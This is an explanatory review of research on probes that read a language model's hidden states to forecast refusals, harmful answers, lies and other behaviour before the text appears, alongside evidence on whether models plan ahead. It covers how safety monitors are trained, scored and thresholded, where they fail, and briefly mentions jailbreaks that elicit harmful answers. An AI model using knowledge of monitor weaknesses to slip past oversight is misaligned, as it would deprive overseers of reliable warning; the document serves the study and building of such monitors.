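# Predicting a Language Model's Refusals, Lies and Harmful Output from Its Internal States Before They Appear in Text

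## What is being predicted, from what, and how far ahead?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every token it reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, or activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate a property of the text, such as whether the answer will be a refusal or will contain harmful instructions, a lie or an endless loop. If the estimate comes early enough, a system can stop or redirect the answer before anyone reads the bad part. Google has already added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

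### How a model writes

To generate each token, a language model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt plus any part of the answer already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the prefix. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and full compliance on the next. A forecast made from the prefix can estimate how likely each outcome is, but it can't remove the randomness.

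Within one round of the loop, each token passes through a stack of layers. A layer takes in a vector and adds two updates to it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update transforms the token's vector without using other tokens. The result, h, is the hidden state for that token at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities.

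Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, or about 131,000 numbers per token. Anyone building a probe has to choose which layer and which token to use. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position has access to the entire input. Probes that use the prompt alone therefore tend to use its final token.

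### How researchers train a probe

Training leaves the model itself unchanged. The researcher runs it on many prompts, saves the hidden state at the chosen layer and position, and labels each finished answer 1 or 0 according to whether it shows the behaviour in question. Then comes the fit. The probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state (together, the vector w) and one offset b, and its output is

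s = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight in w. The sigmoid function maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so 2 becomes 0.88 and −3 becomes 0.05. Fitting adjusts w and b until s is high for the answers with label 1 and low for the rest. Once fitted, the monitor raises an alarm when s reaches a threshold.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, predicted a model's answers to multiple-choice questions before it began to respond. The model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B, wrote an explanation and then picked an option. That option was the label, which a script can extract from the output. The predictor's input was the hidden state at layer 18 of 32 for the last token of the prompt, a colon. Fewer than a thousand examples were often enough to train the predictor.

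Labeling harm takes more work than labeling a choice between A and B, and most researchers use other language models to do it. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had three models judge every complete answer and kept only the answers on which all three agreed. This gives clean labels but removes the borderline cases that a deployed monitor would have to classify.

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before the final answer, so using one label per prompt wastes most of the data. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, cut each trace after its first sentence, after its second, and so on, and had the model write a new final answer from each cut, which gave every cut its own label. They took the hidden state at the end of the last sentence before each cut, compressed it to 50 numbers and fitted a linear probe.

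### Four different targets

Papers on "harm prediction" do not all predict the same thing. Take an invented case. A user asks what to do about a headache, and the model writes 200 tokens. The first 119 are sensible. From token 120 on, the answer recommends a dangerous dose. The correct label depends on the target and on where in the answer the monitor stands:

| Target | At token 40 | At token 118 | At token 150 |
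|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is harmful | no | no | no |
| The answer will be harmful | yes | yes | yes |
| The text so far is harmful | no | no | yes |
| Harm begins within 20 tokens | no | yes | no |

Prompt harmfulness is the easiest of these to label, but it is a poor stand-in for the others. Safety-trained models refuse many harmful prompts, and a subtle rewording can get a harmful answer out of the same model, which is why Wang and colleagues label answers instead. Probes that detect harmful prompts also respond to wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), these probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

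A probe that detects harmful requests does not necessarily predict whether the model will refuse them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports one direction in the hidden states for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction during generation (activation steering) can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's internal classification of the request as harmful or harmless.

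The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, a separate model that checks text as it appears and is designed to classify the text so far. To label the training data, the team had several models continue each unsafe answer from every token, and marked a token as suspect if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A judge model then assessed the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token that failed both tests was labelled unsafe, along with everything after it. The judge is meant to keep predictions about later text out of the labels, so a harmless opening that nearly always leads to something bad still counts as safe.

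*AERIC* (2026), a hidden-state monitor for dialogue, includes a component with nearly the opposite aim. Its label is 1 only if harm starts at the current position or within the next H tokens, where H is a short horizon. Positions earlier than that, and positions after the harm has started, are labelled 0.

### Continuation risk

At token 40, the rest of the headache answer does not exist yet, and another run from the same 40 tokens might end in good advice. A predictor therefore can't be certain that "the answer will be harmful", but it can estimate the continuation risk, which is the probability of a harmful answer over all the ways the model might randomly complete the prefix.

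Nobody can compute this exactly, but sampling gives an estimate. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) drew 16 continuations per prefix, four from each of four models. A safety judge scored each completed text from 0 to 1, and they averaged the scores. If 12 texts scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the estimate would be 0.75. Their example of a prefix with high risk but no violation so far is "To build a bomb, first you must". Because the continuations come from a fixed pool of models, the estimate is for a typical model, and the monitored model may behave differently.

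Kavumba and colleagues object to the easier method of copying the final label back onto every earlier prefix, because it marks openings like "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever the answer later turns out harmful. The objection is fair for any single answer but somewhat weaker over a large training set. The usual training loss is lowest when s equals the actual share of harmful outcomes among cases with the same hidden state, so a flexible enough probe with enough data would still learn the continuation risk. It would need more examples, though, to average out the noise in the copied labels.

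### Onset, lead time and three alarms

The onset is the first token of the undesirable behaviour, which is token 120 in the headache answer. It is hard to locate in real data. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a harm label on every token, but a heuristic assigned the labels. The Qwen team found that human annotators agreed poorly on individual tokens, so it asked them for the earliest unsafe sentence instead. Kavumba and colleagues use those annotations and count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. They reason that such sentences usually open with neutral words, but their rule means an alarm can count as on time after the harmful words have appeared.

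Lead time is the distance between an alarm and the thing it predicts. It may be measured in tokens, sentences or, for a model that acts through tools, steps. The endpoint also varies. Ashok and May predict from the prompt alone, so their lead time spans the whole answer. Chan and colleagues count the sentences of reasoning left before the final response. Neither approach requires marking where the predicted behaviour begins in the text, so neither can measure the distance to that point.

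Suppose three monitors watch the headache answer, where the harmful content starts at token 120, and raise their first alarms at tokens 40, 118 and 150. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tasks for a monitor. Response classification gives one verdict on the finished answer, and by that standard all three monitors were right. Failure detection means raising an alarm once the failure is under way, as the alarm at token 150 does, when 31 harmful tokens are already on the user's screen. Early warning means raising an alarm before the failure starts. The alarm at token 118 gives two tokens of warning, which is enough if the system can stop immediately but not if it checks the score only every 32 tokens.

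The alarm at token 40 has a lead of 80 tokens. If the system stopped there, the user would lose 79 tokens of good advice. A single alarm is also hard to interpret, because a monitor that fires at random will sometimes fire before an onset. We can tell whether such alarms reflect a real sign of trouble only by comparing the monitor with chance over many answers.

### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful. It flags 40 of the harmful ones and 38 of the 950 healthy ones.

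- Recall, the share of failures caught, is 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 40 of 78, or 51%.
- The false-alarm rate, the share of healthy answers flagged, is 38 of 950, or 4%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.625.

Accuracy is 95.2%, which sounds excellent until one notices that a monitor that never fires would get 95%.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common the failure is. Many test sets contain equal numbers of harmful and healthy answers. On a set with 500 of each, the same monitor's precision rises to 95% and its F1 to 0.87, even though its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

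F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. Chan and colleagues treat safe answers as positive, and on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts, guessing at random in proportion to the class sizes gets an F1 of 27 out of 100. *ForeSight* appears to average F1 over both classes. On one benchmark, a text classifier reached 98.94% accuracy with an F1 of 49.73, which would fit a test set of 94 answers where the classifier missed the only harmful one. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 83.06 for their own method on the same set, which would fit catching that answer and raising one false alarm. If so, their method scored 33 points higher only because it caught one harmful answer.

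AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failing answer scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three failing answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The failing answer scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. But if the operator tolerates no false alarms, the threshold has to be above 0.8, and the monitor catches only one of the three failures. Operators usually start by setting a false-alarm budget, which is the largest share of healthy responses the monitor may flag. At a budget of 5%, it could flag at most 47 of the 950 healthy answers above.

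AUROC over whole responses also doesn't measure when a monitor fires. A response's score is often its highest token score, wherever that token lies, so monitors that fire at tokens 40, 118 and 150 can have identical AUROCs. For this reason, De Negri and colleagues score alarms against an annotated onset.

### Two meanings of "early exit"

The older meaning concerns layers. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP*, trace it to work from 2016 that attached extra classifiers to the middle layers of a network. An easy input exits as soon as one of these classifiers is confident, so only hard inputs go through every layer. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) applied the idea to each generated token. It used a small classifier on the hidden state to predict whether a middle layer's top choice would match the last layer's.

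The newer meaning is to stop generating tokens, or generate none, because the outcome is already predictable. If Ashok and May's probe is confident, they return its prediction without generating any text. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe ends a reasoning trace once its confidence in an answer passes a threshold. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) gives a direct way to find out what stopping early would change, which is to keep the first B tokens of the trace, end the reasoning there, and ask the model for its answer.

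Both versions save computation, and both may rely on a classifier over hidden states, so the literatures are easy to mix up. The difference is large for a safety monitor, because a model that skips layers still writes the harmful sentence, just with less computation.

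## Do hidden states contain information about text not yet written?

Hidden states do contain information about text not yet written, but how far ahead it extends depends on the kind of information. In ordinary prose, information about the exact words fades within a few tokens. Broader properties, such as the length of an answer or the option it will pick, can be read before the model has written anything. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as planning, a dispute that matters mainly to people who want to change the answer rather than predict it.

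### Later tokens from a single hidden state

A language model's basic training objective is to predict the next token, so its hidden states might contain no information about the tokens after that. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". In this example, the test is whether the hidden state at "in", from which the model predicts "New", also contains information about "York".

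The simplest method used a linear map to predict the token after next from the state at "in". A stronger method copied the state at "in" from one layer during a run of the original prompt, then pasted it over the last position of an unrelated prompt. If the model then writes about New York, the information must have come from the pasted state, because the unrelated prompt doesn't mention Madison Square Garden. The best version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to bring out the information in the state.

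With the trained vectors, the method predicted the token after next correctly about 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the linear maps and 20.1% for a baseline that used only the preceding token. Its accuracy was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. Accuracy for the token after next was 26% when the model's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% when that confidence was above 90%.

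The 48% somewhat overstates how well later text can be predicted from the hidden state alone. When the transplant method predicts "York", the model already has "New" in its input, so part of the score comes from that text. The tests were also limited to four tokens ahead and to positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are presumably easier.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

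The state may contain "York" simply because choosing "New" more or less requires the model to work out that the place is New York City. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term "breadcrumbs" for information that the model computes for the current token and that happens to help later. The alternative is "pre-caching", where the model computes something of no use for the current token because later tokens will need it.

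"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" describes a toy task in which only pre-caching works well. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and the result of a weighted coin flip. On tails, the correct output is x itself. On heads, it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) for the current number never helps with the current output, but a model that computes the sines only after heads comes up must compute ten at once, which it has little capacity to do. The trained model computed each sine as its number arrived, and linear probes found its value in the first layer's hidden state.

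To measure pre-caching in real language, Wu and colleagues used a method they called myopic training. In normal training, an error on a later token also adjusts the computations at earlier positions. Myopic training prevents this, so each position learns only to predict its own next token. On the toy task, with heads coming up 30% of the time, the myopic model's error was 1.03, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero.

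On English text, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better), while a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33. Myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs account for nearly all of that benefit at this size. Across the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the increase in loss from myopic training grew with model size. Current models are far larger, so the GPT-2 figure probably understates how much pre-caching they do.

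The distinction doesn't affect probing, because a probe can read a breadcrumb as well as a value the model computed for later use.

### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, asked about the answer as a whole. They took four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions, saved the hidden states that the prompt produced, and trained small neural networks with one hidden layer to predict six properties of the coming answer:

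- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal that a story would introduce
- the option chosen after a written explanation
- whether the answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct
- whether the model would take the factually right side on a disputed statement

They call the fifth of these "answer confidence", but the label records whether the answer was right, not how sure the model was.

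Probes predicted all six properties better than chance. They also kept some of their accuracy on new datasets for the same task, such as when moved from GSM8K (grade-school maths) to the harder MATH set. Within a model family, larger models were more predictable, but size did not explain differences between families. Probes worked best on middle layers for length and number of steps, on later layers for the animal and the chosen option, and on almost any layer after the first few for correctness.

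Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted the length of a model's answer far better than the estimates the models gave when prompted. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better.

Two details limit what a forecaster can conclude from this. First, Dong and colleagues report that accuracy on the story and correctness tasks starts high, dips in the middle of the answer and recovers near the end. They interpret the dip as a phase of local, token-by-token writing, but they reused probes trained on prompt states. A state in the middle of an answer might hold the same information in a different direction, which could explain part of the dip. Second, they generated every answer by always taking the most probable token, so each prompt had exactly one answer to predict, without the randomness that a forecaster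 normally faces.

### Decodable does not mean planned

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to calling any of this planning. Consider a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, yet the model needs no plan to count in twos. They propose that a model is planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

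- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a lead-in that fits the word.

Backward planning is the stricter test, because it requires a planned word to affect the words written before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this example doesn't show backward planning.

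They then looked for cases where the lead-in does depend on the later word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" only because "accountant" comes next. They tested five Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and on sums such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the right continuation is "is 1".

| Qwen-3 size | Writes "an" when the noun needs it | Writes "is" when one animal is left |
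|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never, always "a" | mostly fails |
| 4B | sometimes | just under half the time |
| 8B | more often than 4B | always |
| 14B | over 80% of the time | always |

The small models produced the right number when given the correct verb, so arithmetic was not the problem. When they generated the verb themselves, they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

To find the cause, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's feed-forward computation as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In the 14B model, a feature for "accountant" was already active at "is", and it fed into features that promote "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the model had got wrong, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect where the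 right word was "a", which the models write by default. These results are good evidence for both kinds of planning, but only two tokens ahead.

They also reproduced the result of the animal experiment from Dong and colleagues. On Llama-3-8B, probes on the last prompt token reached an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 for the four most common animals, where guessing would get about 0.25. Two of the Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the rest stayed below 0.5.

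Hanna and Ameisen next used activation patching, which tests whether a hidden state affects the output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and lets generation continue. If the output changes to match the prompt the state came from, the state contained information the model uses. Hanna and Ameisen took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the last token's states at every layer. The story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and usually the animal did not change.

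Patching the last token leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model can still attend to the earlier tokens and get the original animal from them. The test shows only that the last token's state does not determine the animal. It does not undermine the forecast, which the rerun confirmed for Llama-3-8B.

### A rhyme that most models encode but do not use

Rhyming couplets suit this kind of test because the last word of the first line sets the rhyme, but the model must write several tokens before the rhyming word. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night".

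In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) first tested ordinary text as a control. They had three open models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, and trained linear probes to predict the token a given distance ahead. A probe counted as right if the actual token was among its top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies alone.

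In couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but here probes at the line break predicted it well. They predicted the word better than probes on the opening tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. In the Gemma-3 family, the advantage over the first token of the second line grew with model size, from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero.

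This may mean that the model is planning the rhyme at the line break. But the line break can attend to "fright", so its state might instead contain a copy of the sound that no later computation uses. Ma and Rui tested this by patching the state. They paired the "fright" prompt with one that was identical except that it ended in "fear", copied the line-break state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". They used five such pairs with 20 random samples each, and repeated the procedure at the last word of the first line.

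Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. With a patch at its best layer, 33 of 62, 63% of runs switched rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). No other model showed a clear effect there at any layer. The following rates come from a variant that patched all layers at once:

| Model | Switched rhyme, patch at last word | Switched rhyme, patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
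| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word changes the rhyme. Around layer 30, this stops working and patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. An attention head is one of the parallel units through which a layer brings in information from earlier tokens. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing all five changed the rhyme in 46% of runs. A stricter test, limited to the route from the rhyme word through those heads to the line break, changed it in 57%.

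No one yet knows why Gemma-3-27B is the exception. Size alone can't explain it, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large. The test used only five prompt pairs, and the switch rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

The other models can rhyme without a plan at the line break. Hanna and Ameisen found that in Qwen-3, features marking the approaching end of a line become active late in the second line, after much of it has been written. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, where the model picks up the sound it has to match.

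In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach a more generous conclusion, calling implicit planning universal. They tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding a steering vector at the end of the first line to push the rhyme from one family of sounds to another. This changed the rhyme in nearly all the models. However, the vector often worked best at the line's last word, and changing the state there is close to changing the word the model has to rhyme with. A model that did not plan, and only looked back at that word when choosing the rhyme, would also switch.

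Maar and colleagues' better evidence comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill the gap. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. An earlier experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they describe, gives similar evidence. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote about hunger "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyming word.

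Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar check on Qwen-3 and got a mostly negative result. Steering the rhyme features changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the 8B and 14B models, but the lead-in written under steering made the new rhyme no more likely than the original lead-in did. The evidence for backward planning in couplets is therefore mixed and seems to vary by model.

### Events in a story and the results of reasoning

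Rhyme is an unusually rigid constraint, and stories are closer to the open-ended text that a safety monitor has to deal with. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues measured how far ahead the events in a story can be predicted. They had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked 23,355 significant events and gave each one or more labels for what it changed, which could be a character's inner state, a relationship between characters, or the outside world. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events.

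The score was average precision, which summarises precision over all alarm thresholds and equals the base rate for a predictor that guesses at random. For the next event, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75, depending on the model, against base rates of 0.43 to 0.47. In every model, they stayed above the base rate for at least four events ahead, roughly a third of an average story of about 12 events. However, predictors that used only the story so far did about as well from the second event onwards, so it is unclear how much of this requires hidden states.

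Jung and colleagues also tried to control the stories with a probe. They took the direction that predicted a relationship event and added it to the hidden states throughout generation. In OLMo-3.1-32B, adding the direction raised the share of relationship events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Doubling the strength gave larger shifts, but some stories became repetitive or incoherent. The method failed in Gemma-4-31B, which had the most accurate probes of the four models. At high strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced the share of relationship events, and many of the stories degenerated.

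Some outcomes cannot be predicted early, because the model has not yet done the computation that determines them. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) probed hidden states along reasoning traces for 12 kinds of task. In one, the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe's probability for the correct answer stayed around 50% as the model counted, then jumped above 90% once it had counted the last digit. On easier tasks, such as commonsense questions, early states could be used to roughly predict the final answer. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching on the question, since the probes became reliable only near the end of the reasoning.

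Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on the task in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, without training probes to predict labels. They compressed blocks of hidden states into short codes and measured how much the codes for the prompt revealed about the codes for later text. The connection extended well beyond the next token when a task required looking far ahead, as in finding a path, but was concentrated on the next token when only local grammar mattered. The hidden states also kept information about correct continuations that the model did not write. This is encouraging for estimating continuation risk, which depends on all the ways an answer might go.

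### What a forecaster needs

A broad property of an answer can be predictable even when its exact wording is not, because many different texts share the property. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible wordings for refusing a request, each with a probability of 0.09%. The chance of a refusal is then 90%, though nobody could predict the wording. So the failure of Ma and Rui's probes at eight tokens is no reason to expect refusals or harmful answers to be unpredictable that far ahead.

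The digit-counting task suggests that a probe on the prompt has little information to use when the outcome depends on reasoning the model has yet to do, so the prediction has to be made later. Prompt states may contain most of the information needed to predict outcomes that depend mainly on something the model has already read, as a refusal often depends on the request.

Forecasting also needs only correlation. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B's hidden state at the line break predicts the rhyme well, even though overwriting that state almost never changes the rhyme. Because the model's output does not depend on the signal, the correlation may not hold on other kinds of prompts. Testing the probe on data unlike its training set can show whether it does, as Dong and colleagues did when they tested theirs across datasets.

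Changing a model's answer by altering its internal states, for example to steer a predicted lie towards honesty, only works if those states affect the answer. The failure with Gemma-4-31B shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a direction that is useful for steering. A system that stops generation when the probe fires avoids this problem, because stopping works whether or not the signal affects the answer.

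## Can behaviour be predicted before or at the first token of the answer?

A probe can predict some behaviour by the first token of the answer, mostly when the outcome depends on the request rather than on reasoning the model has yet to do. In tests by Ashok and May, a probe on the last token of the prompt made a prediction for 83% of requests in one refusal dataset and about 15% in another. It couldn't predict whether an answer would be correct. A probe has more information after the first token is written, because the model has then made its first random choice. ForeSight, the main experiment on first-token forecasts, has so few harmful answers in some of its test sets that its scores on those sets mean little.

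### Skipping the explanation

Ashok and May first used their probe to save computation, skipping the model's explanation only when the probe predicted the final label with enough confidence.

Ashok and May tested early exit on 27 datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. They counted forward passes, or runs of the network, with one for each generated token. Early exit reduced the number of passes by 65% on average, but by only 4.7% on the worst dataset. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they call the loss of accuracy negligible. In their February 2025 version, the largest loss on any dataset was 1.34% (given as 1.4% in the abstract), and average accuracy rose by 0.46%.

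The rise in accuracy is surprising because the probe only guesses what the model would have answered. It probably happened because the probe tended to mispredict the model on the same questions that the model got wrong. Outside the topic datasets there were only two labels, so when the model's answer was wrong and the probe mispredicted it, the probe's guess was correct.

The 65% saving is relative to a model that explains itself before every label. Deciding whether a film review is positive hardly needs an explanation, and asking for the label alone would also have saved most of the tokens, but Ashok and May did not compare the probe with this option. The result is therefore good evidence that, in many cases, the model's internal states at the end of the prompt can predict the label it will give after explaining, but weaker evidence that a probe is the best way to reduce computation.

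They also trained and calibrated probes for multiple-choice and sentiment tasks on every dataset except the one being tested. Inference compute then fell by 81%, more than before, while accuracy dropped by 2.3% on average. The different mix of datasets may explain part of the change. But the larger reduction in compute means that the probe exited more often, when it should ideally exit less often on unfamiliar data, so a threshold that suits the training data can be too permissive on other data.

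The end of the prompt also seems to be about the earliest useful position for a probe. On CosmoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than chance. Accuracy rose slowly through the question and jumped at the last few tokens. Yet the probes' confidence was slightly higher on the early tokens, so a system that relied on it there would exit based on predictions little better than chance.

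### Predicting refusals and broken formats

The same method works for any behaviour that a script can label. For refusals, Ashok and May used two datasets that include unanswerable questions, SelfAware and KnownUnknown, and one of malicious and benign requests, WildJailbreak. They set the threshold so that the probe should be right at least 90% of the time when it makes a prediction. These are the results from the February 2025 version:

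| What the probe predicted | Share of cases with a prediction | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or compliance on WildJailbreak | 83% | over 90% |
| Refusal or answer on SelfAware | 44% | over 90% |
| Refusal or answer on KnownUnknown | just over 15% | over 90% |
| Whether the output follows a JSON format | over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | at least 84% |

WildJailbreak was probably the easiest to predict because the prompt told the model to refuse malicious requests and comply with the rest. A probe that could recognise a malicious request would need little more to predict whether the model would refuse. For the unanswerable questions, the model first reasoned about whether the question had an answer, and its decision could depend on that reasoning. This difference doesn't explain why SelfAware was so much easier than KnownUnknown.

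The shares also depend on the behaviour's base rate. If a model refused 90% of requests, a probe that always predicted a refusal would meet the accuracy target and cover every case, so a high share can only be judged against the base rate.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer past a model's safety training. Ashok and May report in the published version that a warning system built on their probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. The system's usefulness also depends on how many legitimate requests it blocks, since blocking every request would reduce jailbreaking by 100%.

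Predicting the model's own uncertainty was harder, and the probe made predictions for only about 4% of cases. In one version of the task, Ashok and May measured uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. They kept only the most and least certain quarters of the answers, so the 4% comes from an easier problem than a deployed system would have.

The probe also did worse when the model's output was longer, though the correlation was very weak (−0.06). A typical output was an explanation of only a few sentences, so this result doesn't show that the probe would work well on reasoning traces that run to thousands of tokens. For those, prediction from partial reasoning makes more sense.

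### Can a probe tell whether the answer will be correct?

On the multiple-choice questions, Ashok and May's probes performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would pick the wrong option. They suggest that a linear probe can only use knowledge the model has already encoded, so if the model doesn't know which option is right, the probe can't read the right option from its hidden state.

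Other results, however, suggest that behaviour can be predicted this early. Dong and colleagues predicted correctness better than chance from prompt states, as the previous section described. Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes to predict correctness from states just after the question, before any answer token. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, identified internal variables that cause a model's answer and used them to make predictions. They report high AUROC on familiar data, and better results on unfamiliar data than methods that do not use causal variables.

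These findings are partly compatible with Ashok and May's explanation. A model that lacks a fact may still represent that the question is obscure, and obscure questions get more wrong answers. A probe could use this to predict errors without any information about the correct answer. It is unclear why Ashok and May's probes didn't detect it. They had reduced every question to two options, so a model that guessed was right half the time. This makes correctness noisier, but that much noise shouldn't reduce a good probe to chance.

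In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to forecast events. They found that probes on its intermediate layers gave substantially better calibrated probabilities than the model's own. Probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The result also held for two larger general models. Calibration matters for early exit because a confidence threshold is only as reliable as the confidence estimates it uses.

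### What conformal prediction guarantees

Ashok and May describe their thresholds as conformal prediction, a method for turning a classifier's scores into predictions with a provable error rate. The theorem is valid, but it guarantees something different from what an early-warning system needs.

Take nine held-out requests for which the model's behaviour is already known. For each one, write down the probability that the probe gave to what the model really did:

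0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30

Each request's error score is 1 minus that probability, so the scores run from 0.02 to 0.70. Suppose the operator accepts a miss rate of 20%. With n held-out cases and a miss rate ε, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.40. For a new request, the method returns the set of outcomes that score at most 0.40, which means those with a probability of at least 0.60. If the probe gives refusal 0.75 and compliance 0.25, the set is {refuse}. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, the set is empty.

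If the new request comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the true outcome is in the set. This holds even if the probe is bad, but the cutoff is then looser.

The guarantee applies to coverage, the share of all requests whose set contains the true outcome. An operator usually cares about the accuracy of the predictions the system makes, which can be very different from coverage. With a weak probe, the cutoff may be so loose that many sets contain both "refuse" and "comply". These sets always contain the true outcome but don't predict which one will occur, so the system defers to the model.

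Suppose 850 of 1,000 requests get a set with both outcomes and 150 get a single prediction. A 90% coverage guarantee allows 100 misses, and all 100 could be among the 150 single predictions. The system could then be wrong on two-thirds of its single predictions and still meet the guarantee.

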